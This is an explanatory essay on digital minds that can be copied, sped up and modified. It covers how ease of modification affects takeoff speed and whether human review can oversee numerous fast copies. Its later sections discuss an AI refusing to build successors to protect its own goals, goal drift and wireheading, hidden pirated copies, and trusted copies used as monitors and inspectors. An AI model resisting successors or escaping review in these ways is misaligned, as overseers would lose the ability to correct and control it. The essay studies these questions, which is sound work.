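# Overseeing digital minds that can be copied, sped up and modified, and how ease of modification affects the speed of takeoff

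## What digital minds are and the two questions about them

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer, whether or not it is conscious. It can be a brain emulation or an artificial system. A brain emulation, or upload, is a hypothetical program that simulates a particular brain, based on a scan of it. Engineers build or train an artificial system from scratch, and it may work nothing like a brain. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) uses one term for both because both are software, which people can copy, run faster and edit.

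Digital minds can be copied, sped up and modified, which raises two questions. Could people supervise them? And would the ease of modifying them speed up or slow down the arrival of systems far more capable than any human?

As of 2026, artificial systems are widely used, but emulations of people do not exist. Most of these systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on their weights, the numbers set during training. Many now work as agents, which use software tools to take actions over many steps, such as reading files, running code and sending messages. People disagree about whether such a model should be called a "mind", but the answer doesn't change how it can be copied or edited.

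### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the latest broad assessment, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which could imitate her style well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

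Emulating a brain takes recordings of its activity, a map of its wiring and a computer model that combines them. Recording is the least advanced of the three. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution, and the nearest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Mapping is further along, with complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for the worm and the adult fruit fly. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work, but the largest dense reconstruction in mice is still one cubic millimeter of cortex. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large computing clusters, but these simplify the biology and don't use a measured human connectome, because none exists.

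The serious attempts to simulate a brain are on flies. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took the wiring of the fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, and had every neuron follow the same simple rule, adding up its incoming signals and firing when the total crossed a threshold. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about which neurons drive feeding and grooming.

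In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems joined this model to a simulated body, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. It says that learning and hormonal change are largely missing and that controllers trained beforehand to imitate real flies handle the walking. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* makes an objection that seems the right test of the claim. If a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) replaced the brain model, the video would look much the same. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, also denied that anyone had uploaded a fly, after a newer connectome set off a wave of hobby projects in September. He pointed out that a wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not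 their exact strength, their delay or the cells' electrical properties.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, an October 2026 preprint by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, partly answers the objection about the script. It describes a simulation of 172,433 neurons from one female fly's brain and nerve cord (the insect counterpart of a spinal cord). This appears to be the largest nervous system anyone has simulated from its own measured wiring. The researchers trained nothing and used two fixed rules to link the network to a simulated body. In arenas with walls and obstacles, the simulated fly reached 95% of the odor sources. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, keeping each neuron's number and type of connections, the figure fell to 18%. The simulated fly's success therefore depended on the particular wiring, which Eon's video could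 not show.

In the same preprint, only seven of 15 pathways with a known role in the animal met the tests that the researchers had written down in advance. The last link of the escape reflex did not work until they added an electrical connection by hand. I would place the model somewhere between a simulation and an emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues define them, because its wiring comes from one animal but its neurons are generic. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

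Forecasts for larger brains vary. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that mapping the mouse brain's wiring alone could take about five years and $100 million, and expects a human emulation in the next few decades. Eon's date looks very optimistic by comparison. The field also lacks an agreed test of success, so Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for careful definitions and success criteria. For now, almost all the evidence about copying, editing and supervising digital minds has to come from artificial systems.

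### Copies and speed

Copying a present-day model is an ordinary file operation. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fit on a single hard drive. An operator copies the files to another machine, loads them into the memory of its processors and starts the program. The new instance needs no further training because it has the same knowledge, habits and flaws as the old one.

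Each running instance is a copy, and copies diverge as soon as their inputs differ. One might receive a company's tax records and another a faulty program. Each builds up its own history of messages, files and past steps, which shapes what it does next. In most present-day use the weights stay fixed, so copies with very different histories still have identical weights. One loaded set of weights can also serve many conversations at once, so there are usually more copies than sets of weights. Emulated people would drift further apart, because a brain changes its own connections as it learns. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* describes digital copies of a person that each think just like the original at first and then diverge with experience.

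Hardware limits the number of copies because every instance needs memory, processor time and electricity. Sotala compares the role of hardware for digital minds to that of food for human populations. Economics also limits the number, since an owner gains nothing from another copy once it earns less than its hardware costs.

The number of copies that a given stock of computers could run depends on what each mind requires. Sotala cites a range of 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second for emulating a human brain in real time, so the number of emulated people who would fit on the same machines is uncertain by a factor of ten million. Memory may be a tighter limit than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a single top-end graphics processor could do the arithmetic for a simplified mouse brain, but the model would need one to two terabytes of memory and the processor has 288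 gigabytes. Fly brains are small enough to avoid this problem, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a connectome of 166,700 neurons on one reprogrammable chip.

If plenty of computers already exist when the software for a new mind is ready, the number of copies can jump at once. A stock of computers larger than the new mind needs is usually called a hardware overhang. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a developer that has just finished training normally has a modest overhang.

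Serial speed is how fast a single mind thinks compared with a human, regardless of how many minds are running. A mind with twice the serial speed of a person does two seconds' worth of human thinking every second. Sotala calculates that even a 10% advantage amounts to more than an extra month each year.

More hardware buys copies more readily than it buys serial speed. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer science, gives the reason. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish the job faster by a factor of

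1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 95% of a job can be done in parallel, a thousand processors make it just under 20 times faster, and a million processors barely improve on that, because the remaining 5% still runs one step at a time. The same limit applies to teams of copies, which can read a thousand documents at once but cannot speed up a proof in which every step depends on the one before.

### Changing a mind and understanding it

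Developers can change a model in several ways, which differ greatly in cost and in how much of the model they change. The most drastic is retraining, which means running the training process again with different data or a different design to produce new weights. Fine-tuning trains the existing weights further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make a general model better at law or less likely to help with fraud. In a direct edit, an engineer identifies the weights involved in recalling a fact or producing a behavior and changes them without further training.

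The fourth way is to change the program around the model without changing the weights. That program supplies the model's instructions, tools, stored notes and permissions, and controls how many copies work on a task and how they divide it. Changing it can turn a model that could only answer questions into an agent with access to a company's email within a day.

An emulation could also be edited in other ways. Sotala suggests that an upload might alter its simulated neurons to mimic the effects of drugs or neurosurgery.

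Developers can do much of this without understanding the mind they are modifying. Training compares a model's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody decides what any particular weight is for, so developers may end up with a model that passes their tests for reasons they can't state. Sotala describes an even blunter method for digital minds generally, which is to make thousands of copies, alter each in a different way, test them for a long time and delete the ones that turn out no better.

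Researchers can also gain understanding by making changes and watching the results. In Minnick and colleagues' fly, an odor at first activated about 68% of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. The researchers silenced suspect cell types one at a time and in groups, and traced the excess to a loop involving one class of neuron. When they cut the strength of that class's output to 15%, the share of active cells fell to about 7%. The change was targeted and had a known reason behind it, but it was made to a fly, in a circuit that biologists had already studied for years.

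Modifiability is how easily someone can change a mind in an intended way without causing unintended changes elsewhere. Anyone who holds a model's weights can alter any number in them within seconds, but the mind may still be very hard to modify in this sense.

### Takeoff, oversight and why the questions are linked

A superintelligence is an intellect far better than humans in virtually all domains of interest. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is measured by the calendar time it takes. Proposed durations range from hours to decades. Much of the disagreement concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI makes further improvements.

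Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Suppose an agent is repairing a fault in a bank's payment software. Its supervisors need a record of the files it read and the commands it ran, and enough skill to tell whether the repair is sound, which is harder if the agent is the better programmer. They also need to reach a verdict before the new code starts processing payments. Any one of these can fail even if the others succeed. Supervisors may have a complete log but be unable to follow it, or they may correctly judge the repair to be faulty only after a payment has gone out. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help weaker supervisors, often with help from AI, judge the work of stronger systems.

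The question about oversight is whether people can still see what digital minds are doing, judge it and intervene when those minds are numerous, fast and often modified. The question about takeoff is whether the ease of modifying digital minds shortens or lengthens the transition to superintelligence. Sotala raised this second question in 2012, when he named the modifiability of minds and the growth of hardware as the two main unknowns in how quickly digital minds could use their advantages.

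The two questions are linked because speed, copying and modification affect both. A mind that runs faster completes more research in a week, and also does more before a supervisor has finished reading its work. More copies mean more workers, whose actions someone may need to check. An edit can make a model more capable or remove a dangerous habit, but earlier test results may no longer apply after either change.

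Takeoff speed also determines how much time people have for oversight. In a "hard takeoff", as Sotala uses the term, an artificial mind becomes dominant "before humans have the time to properly react". Whether a takeoff is hard therefore depends on how fast people can react as well as how fast the machines advance, so a takeoff lasting the same number of months could be hard for badly prepared supervisors but manageable for others.

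## The argument that easily modified minds improve faster

Sotala compares digital minds with people by their optimization power, meaning an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which includes intelligence as well as allies, money and equipment. He counts as an advantage anything that tends to give a digital mind more optimization power than a human has. He sorts these advantages into hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and freedom from certain human handicaps. A few of the advantages need only more or faster computers. Most depend on modifiability, because they require someone, perhaps the mind itself, to change how the mind works.

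### Which advantages depend on modifiability

A digital mind's serial speed depends almost entirely on hardware, so an operator can make it think faster by moving it to a faster processor, without modifying the mind itself. Copying also requires no modification. A copied worker needs only a machine to run on, whereas a human worker needs nine months of gestation and two or three decades of upbringing before becoming productive.

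Sotala lists extra parallel power among the advantages that rely on modifiability, though it too looks like a hardware advantage. Sotala (2016) gives a reason in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a draft of a later paper. People's mental simulations tend to handle only about three causal factors at once, apparently because working memory is small. Adding memory chips to a simulated brain would not enlarge its working memory, which may depend on how well the brain's networks separate relevant from irrelevant information. Someone would have to redesign those networks before the extra hardware helped.

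Self-improvement depends most directly on modifiability. A digital mind could replace one of its algorithms with a better one, and such gains can be large. Sotala cites a US presidential advisory council's example of a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms for roughly 43,000. This is a favorable example because planning problems are precisely defined and programmers can check the answers, yet the gains still took 15 years.

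A mind might also acquire new mental modules, each specialized for one kind of information. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a module that would let a mind perceive computer code as directly as people perceive color, so that two differently written programs for the same calculation would look alike. A better module for designing modules would let the mind design all later ones faster.

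Copies of a mind won't necessarily cooperate without modification. Copies of a selfish person could compete for the same hardware and wages, and some would benefit from shared work without contributing to it. Sotala suggests that designers could build minds with no self-interest, or that an upload could come to accept its own deletion as long as other copies survived. Minds could also pass skills to one another as self-contained modules, if skills can be separated that way.

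The remaining group is human failings that a digital mind might lack. People asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. A digital mind might edit out that habit. People also tend to assume that other minds work like their own. Sotala warns that if digital minds can modify themselves easily, people's knowledge of them may go out of date faster than people can update it.

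The table follows Sotala's lists, with two additions (better algorithms and editable motivation) that plainly require changing the mind.

| Advantage | What it adds | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | More thinking per calendar day | Hardware |
| Copying | More workers | Hardware |
| Parallel power | More lines of thought at once | Hardware and modifiability |
| Better algorithms | The same work with less computing | Modifiability |
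| New mental modules | Skill in areas where people are weak | Modifiability, helped by hardware |
| Editable motivation | Work without boredom or fatigue | Modifiability |
| Perfect cooperation | Groups without free riders | Modifiability |
| Better communication | Fewer misunderstandings, faster exchange | Modifiability, helped by hardware |
| Transfer of skills | One mind learns and all the others benefit | Modifiability |
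| Freedom from human biases | More reliable reasoning | Modifiability, helped by hardware |

Developers could therefore run many fast copies of a mind without understanding it at all or knowing how to improve it. How easily they can modify the mind determines how much it improves beyond that.

### Hardware growth and the speed explosion

The value of speed and copying depends on how much hardware is available, and Sotala's example shows how uncertain the resulting numbers are. He imagines a digital mind that hijacks 350,000 personal computers, as many as the largest network of hacked machines in the studies he cites. If each were 100 times as powerful as a computer of 2012, and a mind needed 10^13 operations per second, they could run about 12,000 copies. If a mind needed 10^18, the low end of his range for emulating a human, they could not run even one.

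A hardware overhang complicates the argument about modifiability. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom reason that if software is the bottleneck for AI, computers may be able to run it at far more than human speed by the time it is ready. Minds that are hard to understand would then arrive later, when more hardware is available. Takeoff could therefore start with a bigger jump in the speed and number of digital minds, even if they improved slowly after that.

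The jump would be much smaller if the first human-level system needed a supercomputer. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) estimates that a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines within a couple of years, but probably not a million. In its example, a system on rare, expensive hardware might take five years to double its intelligence, while one built from open-source software and ordinary machines might take two months.

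The speed explosion takes the hardware argument to its extreme. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. It assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, as the researchers experience time. Suppose human-level AIs take over the research and always run on the newest machines. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total is

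2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years,

by which time the series has gone through infinitely many doublings. Nobody modifies the minds at any point. They are the same minds on faster and faster machines.

The series no longer holds if any part of a step, such as building the computer, fails to speed up along with the researchers. If each new generation takes three months to manufacture, however fast its designers think, ten doublings take about six and a half years instead of just under four. After that, each doubling takes slightly more than three months, so progress is still extremely fast but never becomes infinite. With two years of manufacturing per generation, the same ten doublings take 24 years.

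Research may also get harder. If each doubling takes twice as much thinking as the one before, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every doubling still takes two calendar years. If the work grows faster than that, each doubling takes longer than the last. Physics sets a final limit, but Sotala cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could reach 10^40 operations per second, far more than any figure he gives for a brain. Manufacturing and research difficulty would slow progress long before computers reached that limit. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete and, according to Chalmers, stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

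The speed explosion is also limited because recent computers have gained mostly in parallel power, which it cannot fully use. Under Amdahl's law, if 95% of a task can be done in parallel, going from 1,000 workers to 2,000 raises the speed-up only from 19.6 to 19.8, while making the original 1,000 think twice as fast raises it to about 39. Reorganizing the task so that only 2.5% of it has to run one step at a time helps the original 1,000 almost as much, raising the speed-up to 38.5. Extra workers are still useful for a larger problem, such as testing twice as many designs. But to finish a fixed task sooner, a team that already has plenty of copies would gain more from a better method, which modification is meant to help find.

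### Design and search

There are two ways to improve a digital mind, design and search. In design, someone understands why the mind works as it does, chooses a change and predicts its effects. In search, the cruder method described earlier, someone tests many altered copies and keeps the best. Loosemore argues that an intelligence explosion can begin only when an AI is smart enough to understand its own design, and that until then the pace of improvement depends on human thinking. Sotala also allows for search, so in his account a lack of understanding slows improvement but doesn't stop it.

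How far design can go depends on whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, or are necessarily a collection of special-case solutions. *How Intelligible is Intelligence* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) calls this the "intelligibility of intelligence". If there is a compact theory, one insight could improve the whole mind, but if intelligence is more like a Swiss army knife, as Sotala puts it, improving one tool leaves the others unchanged. The paper also connects intelligibility with whether people could build AI that is transparent enough to be demonstrably safe at levels far above the human one. Intelligibility could therefore make takeoff faster and supervision easier.

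Sotala also reports an earlier argument, made by Loosemore in 2007, against relying on design. In a complex system, knowing the rule each part follows may not be enough to work out what the whole will do. The simulated fly described earlier is a small example. The researchers had written the rule for every neuron but still needed experiments to trace its excessive response to odors. If minds are generally like this, improvement has to come from systematically exploring related designs.

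Search can succeed even when nobody understands the mind being modified, because a test depends only on what the mind does. Evolution is the main precedent. It produced human intelligence without foresight, as Chalmers points out, so understanding can't be strictly necessary. But evolution was very slow, taking several million years to get from the common ancestor of humans and great apes to modern humans.

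Adding copies speeds up the search for improvements only to a point. Suppose one change in 10,000 is an improvement and each copy takes a month to test one change. A hundred copies would find about one improvement every eight years, and 10,000 copies would find about one a month. A million copies would find about a hundred in the first month, but the tests would still take that month, and someone would then have to check whether the hundred changes worked together.

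The quality of the test matters as much as the number of copies. If the test wrongly passes 1% of useless changes, about a hundred useless changes out of 10,000 candidates will pass along with the single real improvement. A second round of testing would remove most of them but take another month. Changes with a flaw that the test can't detect would pass every round.

In practice the two routes overlap. Chalmers calls a method of making AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He thinks machine learning probably qualifies, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's developers are in roughly this position, since they design the training procedure, which is a form of search, rather than the mind it produces.

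Making a brain emulation more faithful, by contrast, does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers expects emulations to contribute to greater intelligence indirectly, by running on faster hardware or by teaching researchers how brains work. Easy modification is therefore a stronger reason to expect rapid improvement in trained systems than in emulated people.

Salamon and Bostrom go further and write that developers could edit and test AIs "with the speed and precision of editing software". They are right about speed, but in claiming precision they assume that the program's parts have known functions, which isn't true of the weights of a trained network. Experiments are needed to find out how precise such edits are in real models.

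Either route could also run out of improvements. A search that accepts only small gains may reach a design that every small change makes worse. Chalmers replies that a mind can vary in so many ways that some path to a better design is likely, and that designers could also "leap" to a promising design that differs more from the current one. To leap, designers would need enough understanding to identify such a design.

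Chalmers considers diminishing returns a more serious obstacle. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. He doubts that returns fall so fast, arguing that a fairly small advantage in ability over the average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. But one exceptional person is weak evidence about machines, and Turing could build on the work of many other mathematicians.

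### Whether modification could slow the transition

Easy modification may also bring delays. One argument is that every change needs long testing, since some faults appear only after months of use. If a fault takes a year to appear, extra copies won't reveal it sooner. A faster mind might live through that year in a month, but only if its surroundings speed up as well, which is possible in a simulated office but not with a group of customers. Loosemore raises a similar difficulty about slow physical experiments, such as waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. He answers that a clever enough experimenter might find small, quick experiments to run instead. That is plausible for some questions, though he concedes that nobody can tell in advance which ones.

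Changes to a highly modifiable mind have few side effects, so it needs less testing than a mind that is hard to modify. The need for testing therefore supports Sotala's view that poor modifiability slows improvement, but gives little reason to think that good modifiability would. Testing also delays only the developers who do it, and a developer in a race may skip the year of trials and accept the risk.

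Modification may also damage a mind's goals. In wireheading, a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. Sotala's example is an upload who relieves the stress of losing friends by creating a delusion that they are still alive. The upload may then not want to repair the damage. Goals can also drift through many modifications that each look harmless. If each modification had a 1% chance of altering a mind's goals, the goals would have about a 37% chance of remaining unchanged after a hundred modifications.

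Sotala suggests that a mind could try to prove formally that a change preserves its goals, or could test modified copies first. Either would take time, so a cautious mind or developer would move more slowly. Harmful changes themselves would slow progress less reliably than this caution. A developer with backups can delete a wireheaded copy and return to the previous version, and a mind whose goals have drifted may still be excellent at research. Only changes that remove a mind's ability or willingness to do the work slow progress directly. Other harmful changes may go unnoticed, which would make the transition more dangerous without slowing it.

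An AI might also refuse to improve itself. It could worry, as people do, about building something more capable than itself whose goals it can't verify. Chalmers writes that such systems may be "disinclined to create their successors", either because people designed them that way or because the systems realize that successors aren't in their interests. Peter Salib takes a stronger position in his essay *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*.

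The argument requires the AI to have goals that a successor could threaten, to recognize the threat and to have some influence over whether the successor is built. Today developers decide whether to train the next model, and they don't need the current model's consent. An AI with real influence might hesitate, but a single system that strongly favored creating better AI could be enough to start the process. Chalmers thinks this is likely if such a system comes first. If it comes later, other advanced systems may be able to restrain it.

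An AI would have the least reason to refuse modification if it could change itself precisely and confirm that its goals had survived. Its reluctance would therefore be strongest when minds are hard to modify, so poor modifiability would again be the cause of delay. This reluctance would also leave the hardware advantages mostly intact. An AI that did not trust an altered successor might still accept a faster processor or run additional exact copies of itself, although copies that each cared only about their own survival might not trust one another.

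### Whether organizations already have these advantages

According to Sotala, James Bach has objected that none of this would be new, because corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On this view, advanced AI would only give them more of the same kind of power.

Sotala agrees that organizations gain parallel power by adding people, but they do not gain serial speed. A thousand employees can interview a thousand customers at once, but none of them thinks any faster. Procedures such as peer review can reduce bias, but organizations also add biases of their own, such as groupthink. They also become less efficient as they grow, and small interest groups can divert them from their original goals.

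He adds that organizations cannot design new mental modules or enjoy the cooperative advantages of digital minds. This part of the answer is too strong, because a company can hire a statistician, buy specialized software or reorganize a department, and each of these resembles adding a module. But it can't rewrite its employees' minds, run them at ten times their normal speed or make a thousand copies of the best one.

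Bach's comparison is still useful because organizations are a rare case of a powerful agent that can change its own structure. Companies and governments reorganize constantly, and this has not set off an explosive cycle of improvement. Being able to change a structure is evidently not enough if the members stay the same and the people making the changes can't tell which ones will help. A group of digital minds could change its members immediately, but whether it could tell which changes would help depends on how intelligible those members are.

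### How Sotala's conclusion about speed changed

The 2016 draft of Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that an AI takeover within "mere days or weeks" remains plausible, because Sotala could find no practical minimum for how long it would take to reach superhuman ability. He dropped that sentence when he revised the paper for publication in 2017. The revised paper concludes that the speed would depend on how quickly better algorithms and hardware became available. Progress could be very fast if it mainly required scaling up methods that had already produced human-level AI, and slower if it needed new ideas.

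Much of the supporting argument is the same in both versions. Sotala replies to critics who think an AI would have to learn slowly, through contact with the world. Chess players learn much of their skill from published games, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. An AI might master mathematics or software security in a similar way, although he accepts that physics would probably need new experiments.

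The revised conclusion is better because failing to find a minimum time is a reason not to rule out a takeoff of days, but is not evidence that one is likely. The draft's comparison with chimpanzees has a similar limit. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that a moderate change in design can produce a large gain in ability, but we can't infer from this how long a researcher would take to find the next such change.

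Conceptual arguments support the claim that, other things being equal, minds that people or AIs can predictably modify will improve faster than minds they can't modify this way. The conditions for this include quick and reliable tests, enough hardware to run the copies, and returns that do not shrink too fast from one generation to the next. These arguments don't establish how fast the minds would improve. Sotala himself cautioned in 2012 that the debate over hard takeoff draws attention away from digital minds that develop over years or decades, which could also be dangerous. The same premises are compatible with a hard takeoff or with this slower development, depending on how much research each improvement takes and how much faster the improved minds can do it.

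## The argument over whether copying and speed defeat oversight

Even digital minds that improve slowly may be hard to supervise if there are a great many of them and they work much faster than people. Most early writing on this problem concerns brain emulations, but much of its reasoning applies to any mind that an owner can copy.

### How many copies there would be

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to lend a copy of her the money to buy its hardware. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to repay the loan and have a life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she keeps agreeing until lawyers' wages have fallen to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. A few uploads who think this way are enough to set the wage for the whole profession,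 and a large share of contract lawyers could end up being copies of one person.

That lowest income might at first be well above the cost of hardware, since few people would choose to live at subsistence. Hanson expects selection to narrow the gap, because the uploads who accept the lowest wages make the most copies, and lenders seek them out as the most likely to repay. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes the end point under perfect competition, where a copy earns just enough to rent its computer and bandwidth. Artificial systems could reach that point sooner, because their owners don't need to find one that considers such a life worth living.

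Hanson did not expect all this to happen at once. Jobs differ, and new workers learn most of what they need from colleagues. As long as those colleagues are human and machinery runs at a human pace, a very fast mind may not be worth the extra hardware. Higher speeds become worthwhile once whole communities of uploads adopt them. Supervisors might therefore have to oversee large numbers of uploads before they have to oversee very fast ones.

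Cheap copies also make human supervision expensive by comparison. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and does 20 hours of human work in each hour, which a reviewer earning $50 an hour needs an hour to check. Review then accounts for $50 of every $51 spent, and an owner who skips it gets the same output for about a fiftieth of the cost. A law requiring review would limit the number of copies, because owners would stop copying much earlier, when a copy's earnings no longer covered both costs. But one country's rules may not be enough, since Hanson expects that without strong international agreements some other country would go ahead with uploads.

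### Why people might not keep up

Suppose that *N* copies work at *s* times human speed, and that checking an hour's worth of human work takes a fraction *q* of an hour of a reviewer's time. Supervisors then need

*N* × *s* × *q*

full-time reviewers. With 1,000 copies, a speed of 20 and a *q* of 5%, that is 1,000 × 20 × 0.05 = 1,000 people, or one for every copy, even though checking an hour's worth of work takes only three minutes. This assumes that the copies keep office hours. If they run day and night, they work 168 hours a week against a reviewer's 40, and the number of reviewers rises to 4,200.

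A large company could hire 4,200 people, but hiring does little to shorten the wait for each verdict. If a reviewer takes an eight-hour day to reach one, a copy running at 20 times human speed does another 160 hours of work in the meantime, or four working weeks for a person. If the reviewer finds that the copy made a mistake on the first morning, the company may also have to discard everything the copy has built on that mistake.

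The developer could make each copy wait for approval before it continues. An hour's worth of human work then takes 1/*s* hours to do and *q* hours to check, so the overall speed compared with a person is

1 / (1/*s* + *q*).

With the figures above, the copy's effective speed falls from 20 to 10. A faster processor doesn't help much, because the effective speed can't exceed 1/*q*, which here is 20. This is Amdahl's law again, with human review as the step that nobody can speed up. The developer could give a waiting copy other tasks, but any single line of work would stay under the limit. Full human review would therefore slow a takeoff considerably, which is a good reason to want it, but a developer in a race might drop it to avoid the delay.

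*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for controlling advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to AI research. While people still do half of the work, automating more of it brings modest gains, and observers may conclude that progress is under control. If the human share then falls from 50% to 1%, research could become 99 times faster by the survey's estimate, though Amdahl's law limits the gain to 50 times. Either speedup would leave supervisors with far less time than they were used to.

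A *q* of 5% is also optimistic for many kinds of work. It might be about right for a program with clear tests, but checking a new scientific argument can take as long as writing it, and extra time won't help a reviewer who can't understand the argument. People may also stop checking long before the work becomes too hard for them to check. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe APACHE, an expert system that gives doctors medical advice. Doctors who come to trust such a system may begin to follow its recommendations automatically, and a colleague who disagrees may find the recommendations hard to challenge. In some missile defense systems, the operator has only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. These are narrow systems, so even without superintelligence, a person can keep the formal right to decide but lose most of the ability to do so.

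Reviewers work faster when they know a system's habits, because they know where to look for mistakes. Sotala warned that this knowledge may not last if minds are easy to modify. If reviewers need six months to learn a version's typical mistakes and a new version appears every three months, two newer versions will have appeared by the time they finish. Sotala adds that a mind that keeps modifying itself may also lose its understanding of ordinary people.

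A developer could hold each version fixed until the reviewers caught up, but this would postpone improvements. Competition makes developers less likely to wait. Shulman worries about changes that make an emulation more productive but also raise the risk of insanity or altered values. If every group of emulations is close to subsistence, one that refuses such a change may be unable to pay for its hardware.

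All of this assumes that supervisors know how many copies exist. Hanson warns that if pirates steal a single copy of an upload, millions of illicit copies could end up working in hidden places. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. That is a much larger and more intrusive task than reviewing the work of known copies.

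### How copying could help supervisors

Employers learn about job applicants from an interview and perhaps a trial period. They can't repeat the interview with the same person in exactly the same state, and whoever they hire will keep changing afterwards. Shulman's paper explains how copying could remove both limits. Supervisors would save an emulation's state, run many copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly to understand its loyalties. If they were satisfied, they could put any number of identical copies to work. They would delete each copy after a short period, before experience could change its values, and start a fresh one from the same saved state.

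The faster a copy runs, the more experience it gains between these resets. At 20 times human speed, a copy lives through a year in about 18 days, so one tested a month ago has since had well over a year of new experience. To limit each copy to eight hours of its own time, supervisors would have to reset it every 24 minutes.

Many jobs take longer than that to learn. Shulman suggests letting a copy study the background, saving its state again, and using copies of this new state for short pieces of the work. But the new state belongs to a slightly different mind from the one that passed the tests. Supervisors would have to test it again or assume that the studying had changed nothing important. More specialized work would require more of these states, and Shulman doesn't estimate how much work it would take to test them all.

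Emulated people would also have to accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. This is fairly weak evidence that emulations would accept deletion, as he partly concedes, because the question was about having a successor, not about dying while a sibling copy lives on. Present-day models raise no such practical obstacle, since an operator can return a model with fixed weights to an earlier state by starting a new session without the old notes and messages.

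The larger benefit is that trusted copies could supervise other digital minds. They would be as cheap to run and as fast as the minds they watched, which would deal with the shortage of reviewers and the delay. Shulman imagines a government with one trusted copy for every other resident. It could use them to prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction or enforce limits on copying and on experiments with emulations.

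He also applies the idea to treaties. Two countries that distrust each other could send out joint inspection teams, with copies from each side on every team. The team members would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all would see the same information. Each could independently alert the world if it found a violation. Their messages would be short and public, so that nobody could hide coded information in them, and regular resets would erase whatever else the inspectors had learned. A country could then let inspectors in without giving away its military secrets.

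Agreeing on an inspector is the difficult part. Bostrom and Shulman consider having two rivals build one together, but this fails if either side can't detect a flaw that the other has hidden in it. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design the inspector and the more skilled side could examine it, which works only if the less skilled side can build one that is good enough. They also write that even when an AI is trustworthy, people would find it hard to verify this, especially if the AI is capable of sophisticated strategic thinking. Shulman's earlier plan depends on tests that can verify an AI's trustworthiness.

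### Tyranny and resets

Shulman warns that the same methods could sustain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A ruler today depends on soldiers and officials who may change their minds or refuse an order. A force of copies of one loyal mind, reset before their loyalty could weaken, would remove that check. Bostrom and Shulman add that such a ruler would have less need to satisfy the public or the wider elite. They recommend that nobody build autonomous AI police or military forces without joint supervision by several groups in society.

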